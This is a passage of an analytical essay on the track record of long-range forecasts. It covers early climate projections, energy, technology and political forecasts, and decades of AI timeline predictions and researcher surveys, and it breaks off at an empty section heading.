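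The forecasts were more accurate for coal and gas combined, because overestimates of one fuel partly offset underestimates of the other. The IIASA low scenario and Lovins's forecast also got the total about right but the mix of fuels wrong. An accurate total can still give a wrong CO2 forecast, because a gas plant emits roughly half as much CO2 as a coal plant for the same electricity.

Dessler blames the forecast errors on surprises in technology, politics and war. The agency's 2023 and 2025 forecasts assumed that the Biden administration's clean-energy law would stay in force, while its 2026 forecast assumed it would not. The 2026 forecast differs greatly from the earlier two, and energy models cannot predict elections. He concludes that nobody knows what the switch away from fossil fuels will cost, and that most past errors have made it look more expensive than it was.

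The IPCC's record on inputs is mixed. According to Hausfather and colleagues, the forcing in its 1996 projection fell within the range of estimates of what happened, while the forcing in its 1990 and 2001 projections fell outside it. Since then the IPCC has relied on sets of pathways, which in its 2013 report ranged from RCP2.6, with very deep emissions cuts, to RCP8.5, which assumes heavy growth in coal use.

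The 2025 Department of Energy panel called the highest emissions scenarios implausible. The decline of coal in the United States gives that view some support, but a trend in one country can't show how much fossil fuel the world will burn. Nordhaus and Yohe identified the underlying problem in 1983, when they complained that scenario studies gave policymakers no way to tell whether the "high" case had one chance in ten or one in a hundred. Scenarios without probabilities are hard to score because almost any outcome will fall within their range. Readers can also treat an extreme case as the forecast, as many did with Hansen's scenario A.

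### Why did such large errors do so little harm to temperature?

The worst overestimate of CO2 in the old papers was about 40 ppm. An error that size would put 2017 at 447 ppm, compared with the measured 407.

1. The extra forcing is 5.35 × ln(447 / 407), or about 0.50 watts per square metre.
2. With a transient climate response of 1.8°C, the extra warming is 1.8 × 0.50 / 3.7, or about 0.24°C.
3. Over the 40 years since 1977, that is 0.06°C per decade.

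The planet warmed by about 0.2°C per decade over that time, so the mistake makes the forecast warming rate about 30 percent too high. The forecast's skill score would be about 0.7 if everything else were right.

That 40 ppm error comes from a much larger error in emissions. The table starts in 1977 with 334 ppm of CO2 and emissions of 5 billion tons of carbon a year, and again assumes that half of the carbon stays in the air. In one path, emissions grow by 2 percent a year, which roughly reproduces the measured CO2 level. In the other, they grow by 4 percent a year, the rate in Hansen's fast-growth case from 1981.

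| Length of forecast | Yearly emissions, 4% path compared with 2% path | CO2, 2% path | CO2, 4% path | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.4 times | 363 ppm | 369 ppm | 0.05°C |
| 40 years | 2.1 times | 405 ppm | 446 ppm | 0.25°C |
| 100 years | 6.8 times | 700 ppm | 1,787 ppm | 2.4°C |

After 40 years, the forecaster's figure for yearly emissions is more than double the true value, but the forecast CO2 level is only 10 percent too high. The CO2 error is smaller mostly because both paths start with the same 334 ppm already in the air, and each year's emissions add only a little to it. The error in the growth rate also has little effect at first, so the paths barely separate for the first 20 years.

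The ocean's delay helps too, because some of the warming of the following decades was already on its way whatever anyone burned.

Forcing rises with the logarithm of CO2 concentration, so each extra ppm adds 0.016 watts per square metre at 334 ppm but 0.012 at 447 ppm. This reduces the effect of the 40 ppm error by only about a fifth. The error added 0.50 watts per square metre, and it would have added 0.64 if every ppm had kept its 1977 effect.

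### When the protection runs out

Over a century, the difference between 2 and 4 percent annual growth in fuel use changes warming by 2.4°C, about ten times as much as over 40 years. The table overstates the gap, because nobody expects fuel use to grow by 4 percent a year for that long, but Nordhaus and Yohe's more careful work also gave a wide range for 2100, from 540 ppm of CO2 at the 5th percentile to 1,440 at the 95th. The difference in forcing is about 5.2 watts per square metre, or 2.6°C of warming at a transient response of 1.8°C. They wrote that inertia in the economy and the carbon cycle makes the first 25 to 50 years look fairly certain, and that the uncertainty then becomes extremely large.

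Uncertainty about how the climate responds to CO2 matters less that far ahead. On their median path of 770 ppm, the IPCC's likely range for the transient response, 1.4 to 2.2°C, gives between about 1.7 and 2.6°C of warming from CO2 after 1980. That is a spread of about 1°C, compared with a spread of 2.6°C from uncertainty about emissions. The climate range covers about two-thirds of the probability and the emissions range covers 90 percent, but adjusting for that difference would not close the gap.

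This protection against forecast errors is also limited to gases that build up slowly. Aerosols don't accumulate, so there was no existing stock to dilute Rasool and Schneider's error about dust, and it carried over fully into the cooling they projected. CFCs do accumulate, but their warming effect doesn't follow the logarithmic relationship that applies to CO2, so that relationship did not reduce the error in Hansen's scenario A.

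## What separated the long-range forecasts that held up from those that failed?

Forecasters can get a warming rate wrong by misjudging the planet's response, by misjudging the inputs, or by chance. In most of the early projections, the physics of radiation limited errors in the response, and the slow build-up of CO2 limited the effect of errors in the inputs. Most of the failed forecasts of the same period lacked one of these limits.

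The table compares six forecasts or groups of forecasts on six features that might explain why some held up. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Forecast | Law for the response | Average over a large area | Stated inputs | Slow driver | Signal above noise | Steady measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, 12 projections, 1970–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Average skill 0.74 |
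| Rasool and Schneider's CO2 warming, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Skill 0.19 |
| National Defense University survey, 1978 | Left to each expert | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Skill 0.20 |
| Hudson and Jorgensen's US energy use, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 63% too high |
| Hoffman's sea level, 1980s | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lowest likely rise about twice the current path |
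| Tropical Pacific contrast, recent models | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong direction in most models |

Rasool and Schneider's projection has a yes in every column and still failed, so the six features together do not guarantee success.

### A law for the response

Manabe, Sawyer and Broecker forecast warming, contrary to the recent temperature trend, because they could calculate, or take from others' work, how much infrared radiation extra CO2 absorbs. That calculation does not depend on recent temperatures, and it holds at CO2 concentrations that nobody has yet measured. Economic relationships are less dependable outside the conditions in which people measured them, which is largely why Hudson and Jorgensen's forecast was wrong even though their energy prices were nearly right.

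Machine-learning weather models have the same limit. Gavin Schmidt's *¡AI Caramba!* (2024) describes systems that learn from 45 years of weather and come close to physics-based forecasts for five to seven days ahead. The weather they forecast nearly always resembles something in their training data, but the climate of 2050 or 2100 will not. These systems also do not track greenhouse gases, so they have no climate sensitivity.

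A basis in physics does not fully explain which forecasts held up. Rasool and Schneider also calculated the climate's response from physics, and got it badly wrong. Ice sheets obey physical laws too, but in the 1980s nobody could use those laws to calculate how fast ice would be lost. IIASA's central path for carbon emissions has held up for four decades, although it came from judgements about economic growth and fuel use rather than physical laws.

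### A driver that builds up slowly

Because CO2 accumulates, even large errors in projected emissions had little effect on temperature forecasts over 40 years. Each year's energy use, by contrast, is a new amount, so a forecast of it reflects the full error in the growth rate.

A slow-changing driver makes a long-range forecast more reliable only if it really causes the outcome and something physical keeps it slow. Before 1973, US energy use had risen smoothly for decades and looked as predictable as atmospheric CO2. But people could cut energy use within a few years when prices rose, while atmospheric CO2 could not have fallen that fast whatever anyone did. The natural cycle in Broecker's forecast was also slow, but it failed as a predictor because it did not exist outside one ice core.

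### Averages and noise

A global average removes much of the noise that makes regional forecasts hard, but it works only on errors that differ from place to place. If chance shifts the trend in each of *n* regions by σ, and any two regions have a correlation of ρ, chance shifts the average by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging over many regions reduces forecast error much less when the regional errors are correlated. If the errors in ten regional warming forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.2°C per decade, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.06°C per decade when they are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.15°C, and adding more regions hardly helps. US energy use in 2000 was a total over more than 100 million households and firms, yet the pre-embargo forecast was 95 percent too high because the oil shocks affected everyone at once and the errors did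 not cancel. Some regional forecasts did hold up, and Stouffer, Manabe and Bryan's 1989 model correctly projected that the Southern Ocean would warm more slowly than the rest of the world.

Warming of 0.2°C per decade adds up to 0.6°C over 30 years, about five times what El Niño added to 2024. A trend that large explains why it was possible to forecast global temperature, but not why Manabe did well and the National Defense University's experts did badly, because both were trying to forecast almost the same quantity.

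### Stated inputs and a steady measure

When forecasters state the inputs their forecast depends on, it is easier to find out why the forecast was wrong. Hansen's team published the gas concentrations it assumed, so later researchers could separate the error in those concentrations from the error in the climate model. But stating the inputs does not make a forecast accurate. Hudson and Jorgenson, for example, stated theirs, and their forecast was still wrong.

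A forecast also can't be tested if the condition it depends on never occurs. The 1983 "nuclear winter" study, for example, projected that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet, and no such war has happened.

Consistent measurement also makes it possible to check forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but her team could judge the accuracy of only 435. Some of the rest concerned the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which no longer existed, and others used gross national product, which fell out of use in the 1990s. Global temperature has kept the same meaning since the nineteenth century, apart from the small mismatch between air and sea readings. But forecasts of US energy use were wrong even though it has also been measured consistently.

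### Why climate is predictable when weather is not

In the early 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that two runs of a simple weather model, started from almost identical conditions, drifted apart until they had nothing in common. This limits how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, and better models can extend that limit only slowly. If an error in today's temperature doubles every two days, an error of 0.1°C grows to 3.2°C in ten days. Halving the starting error, which might take years of work on instruments, would delay reaching 3.2°C by two days.

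Schmidt calls weather forecasting an initial-value problem, because the answer depends on the atmosphere's starting state. Climate projection is mostly a boundary-value problem, which depends on outside conditions that set the range of possible weather, such as greenhouse gas levels, the sun's strength, the Earth's orbit and particle emissions. For example, anyone can forecast that July in Berlin will be warmer than January because of the Earth's tilt, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a given day next July. Lorenz drew the same distinction in 1975 between what he called predictions of the first and second kind.

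The energy balance model shows why the starting point matters so little for global temperature. If C is the heat capacity of the surface layer, F the forcing and T the warming, then

C × dT/dt = F − λT

Two runs with the same forcing and different starting temperatures have a gap between them, D, that shrinks over time:

D(t) = D₀ × e^(−λt/C)

The top 100 metres of ocean has a heat capacity, C, of about 4.2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per degree. With λ at 1.32 watts per square metre per degree, the value in Hansen's 1981 model, C/λ is about ten years. An error of 0.2°C in the starting temperature therefore shrinks to 0.07°C after ten years and 0.01°C after 30, whereas errors in the starting conditions of a weather forecast grow.

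In the real ocean, the effects of the starting state last longer than this because the deep water takes centuries to adjust, which is one reason forecasts for a single decade are difficult. Some parts of the climate are also more like weather in their sensitivity to small differences. If an ice sheet is close to collapse, a small difference in its present state could lead to a large difference in sea level. Forecasters still have to supply the boundary conditions, which Charney's group declined to do.

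### Did more complex models do better?

The scores that Hausfather and colleagues published allow a rough comparison of general circulation models with simpler methods. Four of their 17 projections, Hansen's three from 1988 and Manabe and Stouffer's from 1993, came directly from general circulation models. The other 13 came from simpler methods, including the energy balance models in the first three IPCC reports.

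| | Projections | Average skill, warming over time | Average skill, implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler methods | 13 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| General circulation models | 4 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The complex models did no better than the simple ones on the planet's response, and they did worse on warming over time, mainly because of the gases Hansen's team assumed. Four projections from two laboratories are a small sample, and the simple models relied on more elaborate ones for their climate sensitivity. Still, these results don't suggest that forecasters needed a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere to get the global average right. The newest models are the most elaborate, and RealClimate describes the spread in their climate sensitivity as excessive.

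Schmidt argued that the success of both simple and complex models should raise confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. That gives the complex models too much credit, because matching the global average is only weak evidence that they simulate winds and ocean currents correctly. Complexity did not help the energy forecasters at IIASA much either, since Keepin could match their linked models' results with a hand calculator.

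### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

The next step is to see whether the same features matter in other fields. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts usually are for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He concluded that he had learned little from past forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons. The climate projections avoid about half of those problems.

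| Muehlhauser's reason | Does it apply to the early climate projections? |
|---|---|
| Forecasters word their forecasts too vaguely to judge | No. They gave temperatures and dates. |
| The facts needed to check a forecast are hard to find | Not for temperature. Past forcing is uncertain. |
| Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence | Mostly yes. They usually gave single curves or scenarios without odds. |
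| There is no simple baseline for comparison | No. "No change" is available. |
| The incentive to be accurate is weak or unclear | Yes. Nobody scored them systematically for decades. |
| Few studies can show what made a forecast accurate | Yes. |
| Past forecasts may differ from the ones people need now | Yes, for anyone outside climate science. |

The most common problem in Muehlhauser's examples is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that CO2 would reach 380 ppm by 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 10 ppm too high.

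The lack of a baseline matters as much, because a forecaster can be right nearly every time by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world's population will still exceed 5 billion in ten years. Without stated confidence levels, nobody can tell whether a forecaster who is right half the time is badly overconfident or well calibrated.

Muehlhauser wanted a large and varied set of forecasts and ruled out studies confined to a narrow domain, such as a handful of environmental indicators, so the climate projections would not have met his criteria. Their narrowness partly explains their advantages on the first four points.

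### Technology forecasts

The best-known test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45 percent earned an average rating of "Okay" or better. The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

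Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates in their main list of 100 innovations. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considered whether they could have meant something weaker. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. The main 100 had to be likelier than that, so they must have put each above 83 percent. About half as many came true as they expected.

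Larger studies give hit rates from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a hit.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues 2013 | Technology | 1–10 | Event came within 30% of the forecast interval | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues 2013 | Technology | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins 2018 | 435, in six fields | 10 or more | Same | 35% |
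| Albright 2002 | 100 innovations | 33 | Panel's average rating | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti 2018 | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Technology existed by 2020 (average of graded scores) | 76% |

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes and found that only a forecast's method and time horizon significantly affected its accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

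Five years later Mullins, one of the same researchers, applied the same 30 percent rule to longer forecasts and found that the hit rate did not fall with distance. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time and those for more than 20 years ahead 36 percent. But the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one, so equal hit rates hide larger errors in years among the longer forecasts. Hit rates also depend heavily on the choice of documents. Technology forecasts in the 2018 sample had a hit rate of 37 percent, compared with 14 percent for long-range ones in the 2013 sample.

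Trend extrapolation, models and scenario exercises scored clearly above an uninformed guess, which Mullins put at 21 percent, but expert opinion, at 17 percent, did not. Mullins reports that every method beat guessing, but her test could show only that a method was worse, and not finding that doesn't mean the method was better. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so expert opinion's low score may be due more to that report than to the method. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, did not find the 21 percent baseline convincing.

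Success rates also differed by subject, at 41 percent for forecasts of population and related trends and 18 percent for economic forecasts. That fits the idea that forecasts do better when the causes behind them change slowly, because most of the adults of 20 years from now have already been born. But only 4 of the 15 forecasts that Mullins checked from the IPCC's 1990 report were hits, although that report's global temperature projection had a skill score of 0.63. A forecast can miss its date by too much to count as a hit and still be much more accurate than assuming no change.

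Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached the most optimistic result, an accuracy of 76 percent. They took 81 statements about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in any country had tested a working system, sold it or used it, even experimentally. A technology that arrived 15 years early was therefore a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would probably have called it a miss. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to grade, and they could not count technologies that nobody had forecast, though they regard such omissions as just as serious as false predictions. They repeated the 76 percent figure in 2025 in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for NATO.

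All three groups found that forecasts about computing and information did best. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the computer and communication forecasts correct, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robotics but could not explain it. Albright suggested that these forecasts did well because capability was already rising and cost already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. But no law of physics guaranteed that those trends would continue, and the trends that energy forecasters relied on broke. A steady trend can support good forecasts for 30 years, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether it will continue.

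### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected forecasts from political experts since the 1980s, using questions precise enough to score. In the results he published in 2005, accuracy fell towards chance after about five years, though Muehlhauser found the fall smaller than people often assume. Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

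More of the forecasts have since reached their target dates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose to study which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run because both change slowly.

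The forecasts were scored by AUC, the chance that a forecaster assigned a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead and generalists scored 0.89. The specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. Borders were harder to forecast, with a score of 0.86 even five years ahead, and specialists did no better on them than generalists.

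The follow-up suggests that the questions were easy compared with those in other forecasting tournaments and that the forecasters were unusually good. Both probably contributed. A country that wants nuclear weapons usually needs many years and leaves signs that a specialist can read in advance. Borders also change slowly on average, but they can stay still for decades and then change within months, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. AUC measures how well forecasters rank countries by risk, so a forecaster can score well while overstating every risk.

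The political results support one part of the climate explanation, that slow-changing quantities can be predicted. The slow-changing quantity was predictable for 25 years even though forecasters had no law for how states behave. But without a physical reason for the slowness, they could not know which of these quantities would suddenly change.

### Are the remembered forecasts the lucky ones?

People remember forecasts that came true. Muehlhauser found that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list successful predictions, while skeptics tend to list famous failures. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's study, praises the study for assessing a whole set of forecasts instead of cherry-picking.

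If 100 people in 1970 had each picked a warming rate at random between −0.2 and 0.6°C per decade, about 17 would have come within a third of the true rate, 0.2°C per decade. A historian who found only those 17 guesses would wrongly conclude that people in 1970 could forecast the climate.

Hausfather and colleagues reduced the risk of counting only successes by scoring every paper they found that met their search criteria, regardless of its accuracy. Their list includes Rasool and Schneider's paper, which a list of successes would have left out. Ten of the 13 projections published by 1988 came within about a third of the measured rate. If each had been a random guess with a one in six chance of coming that close, ten or more would have succeeded about three times in a million. The Exxon projections, which scored about as well, are further evidence because many of them were in internal memos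 and had not been kept for their accuracy.

The search still favoured forecasters who already thought CO2 was the main cause of climate change, because those who expected dust or natural cycles to cool the planet had little reason to publish a CO2 path. The 1978 survey would not have qualified either. Hausfather and colleagues also count something as a projection only if the real forcing turned out "qualitatively similar" to the assumed forcing. Nobody can apply that test until the outcome is known, and it excludes forecasts whose inputs were completely wrong, perhaps including Rasool and Schneider's on dust.

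The calculation also treats the 13 projections as independent, although many of them used the same laboratory's estimate of climate sensitivity. If they amount to only three independent attempts, two of which succeeded, the chance of doing that well by guessing is about 7 percent. The true chance is probably between these two figures.

The forecasts can also be checked against only one climate history. One reader of Schmidt's post argued that measuring from around 1940 would give a transient climate response of about 1.3°C, lower than most of the old models implied. A cool starting point may have made the early forecasts look more accurate than they were.

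The good climate projections had a physical law, a slow driver, a global average and a strong signal all at once, so no one can cleanly separate the possible causes of their success or test how they would have done without one of them. Comparisons with forecasts of energy, sea level and politics are the nearest substitute for such a test. They suggest that the law and the slow driver mattered most, but those forecasts also differ from the climate projections in many other ways.

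## How have decades-ahead forecasts of AI turned out so far?

AI researchers have forecast human-level machines since the 1950s, and most of the dates they named before 1980 passed without one. Some recent forecasts have instead predicted progress too late. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In a large survey three years earlier, AI researchers had rated solving such a problem as one of the few tasks that would probably take AI more than ten years.

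Most AI forecasts predict when an event will happen, so they can't be scored the way projections of a warming rate are. The simplest measure is how many years early or late the predicted date was. The equivalent of the "no change" benchmark is to assume that the event won't happen by that date. This assumption would have been right for every forecast that human-level AI would arrive before 2000.

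### What did the founders of AI expect?

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". That had not happened by 1980. Many people date the sentence to 1965, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* does, but it had not happened by 1985 either.

Muehlhauser (2016) reread the original texts of early AI forecasts and concluded that people often exaggerate how extravagant the forecasts were. Simon also said that humans would keep the jobs where their comparative advantage was greatest, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service, so his forecast about employment was fairly modest. But he set no such limit on what computers would be technically able to do, and in 1980 they could do only a small part of human work.

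The table gives other early forecasts that Muehlhauser collected.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Not met |
| Good, 1962 | Machines start an explosive development in science | 1978 | Not met |
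| Marvin Minsky, AI researcher, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Not met |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far more intelligent than any person | 1984–2004 | Not met |

Good's central date for the machine moved from 1979 in his 1959 forecast, 20 years away, to 1994 in his last forecast in 1970, 24 years away. The table leaves out the most notorious forecast of the period. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it.

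The founders of AI underestimated the difficulty of the software far more than the difficulty of the hardware. In 1961 Minsky thought the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704 but did not come close to matching human intelligence in such areas.

Some of their contemporaries doubted them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce of Bell Labs heard Minsky's optimistic bets at a panel discussion and asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

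### What did 67 computer scientists expect in 1972?

The earliest known survey supports that suspicion. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They were asked how many years would pass before a computing system had adult human-level intelligence. Michie warned that nobody had an objective basis for such a forecast and that he could only record opinions.

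| Years until adult human level | Share of answers | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 42% | None |

In Michie's poll, the most optimistic quarter of forecasts had failed by 1992, and the middle group's forecasts expired in 2022. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, calculated that the median answer was fifty years, and noted in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that this was longer than the median in almost all later surveys. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who had 35 years in mind may have chosen 50.

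The median forecast would have been four years early over a span of 54, an excellent result, if human-level AI were dated to 2026, but 38 years early if the true date turns out to be 2060. People can disagree about which case applies because the poll did not define "adult human level". It could have used the seven abilities that Michie, in the same article, says an artificial intelligence should have, which include planning, recovering when a plan fails, accepting new goals and learning from its own record. A question about those abilities would be much easier to settle today.

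The poll's median was much more cautious than the famous individual forecasts. AI Impacts' later *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also found that people who predict AI in public statements name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

### Did forecasts based on computing power do better?

After the early disappointments, researchers mostly stopped putting dates on their forecasts. A later search for published forecasts found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men projected the growth of computing power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Such a forecast combines a projection of computing power with the claim that enough of it will produce intelligence.

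The forecast growth in computing speed has held up well. The fastest supercomputers are now more than ten million times faster than those of 1993. It is harder to say when computers matched the brain. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that matching hardware was ten to forty years away, that is, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be ten billion times too slow. If the first minority was right, supercomputers passed the brain in the mid-2000s and human-level AI did not follow, but if the second was right, they are still hundreds of times too slow.

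*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes that workshop and makes its own forecast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued from the steady improvement in hardware that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence had not arrived when the thirty years ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

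Vinge expected the software for intelligent machines to need many false starts, so he thought the machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s if machines could not take over the complex work of designing better hardware, and said this would be a sign that he was wrong. Computing power as a whole kept growing, which is some evidence in his favour.

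The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of argument in books published in 1999 and 2005. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he extended the exponential growth of computing back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays. He expected the total power of computers to exceed that of human brains within a few decades, and superhuman AI to appear at about the same time. He put this "singularity" around 2045. He has also repeatedly forecast that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell a computer from a person in conversation.

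Neither date has arrived. The 2029 forecast may already have come true, depending on which version of the test counts. Chatbots can pass short versions, but a long conversation with expert judges is much harder.

Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates look far better than Simon's. But they wrote decades later and knew that the field's founders had failed, so the comparison can't show that their method was better. Their success in forecasting computing power also doesn't make their dates for AI reliable, because those depend on how much computing power intelligence requires and how long the software takes to develop.

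### Was AI always twenty years away?

A standard joke is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this claim on 257 predictions that researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

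About a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the forecast. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Forecasts fifty years apart were common. The researchers also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

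Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that AI experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. They both agreed that the finding was wrong.

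Armstrong then sorted the predictions into four groups.

| Group | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, and other AI researchers were about half as likely as they were to expect it within 10 to 25 years. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the predictions in a cleaned-up version of the database came from three sources: the early AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met online in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The database is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

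The joke may also be out of date. A 2010 forecast looking 15 to 25 years ahead points to 2025 to 2035, so it is too early to call most of the recent forecasts in the database failures.

### How far have researchers' median dates moved?

Larger and more systematic surveys began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares three rounds, the last of which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

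| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Over the same two periods, the forecast date for every job moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2022 survey closed in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By comparison, scientists' estimated range for climate sensitivity stayed nearly the same for four decades.

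The forecast dates for jobs and tasks differ by about seventy years, though they should be close together because jobs consist of tasks. The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the researchers named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers put it 17 years away. The answers of the other half, who gave probabilities for fixed years, put it 34 years away. A third method used researchers' estimates of how much of the way to human level their own area had come while they worked in it. Extending that progress gave a median of 19 years.

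A median date from such a survey is therefore uncertain by decades, even apart from whether the researchers are right. The 1978 temperature survey had a similar weakness, since its printed graph may have biased answers towards no change.

Newer surveys disagree with one another even more. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists and others about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's median date was 2050.

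That date assumes such a system arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Allowing for the other 20 percent, the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Its respondents volunteered for an online survey about AI progress, and people who expect rapid change are more likely to do that.

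The panel has raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040. It rates that impact on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate for several years, but that evidence comes from short-range questions.

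### How have the dated task forecasts done?

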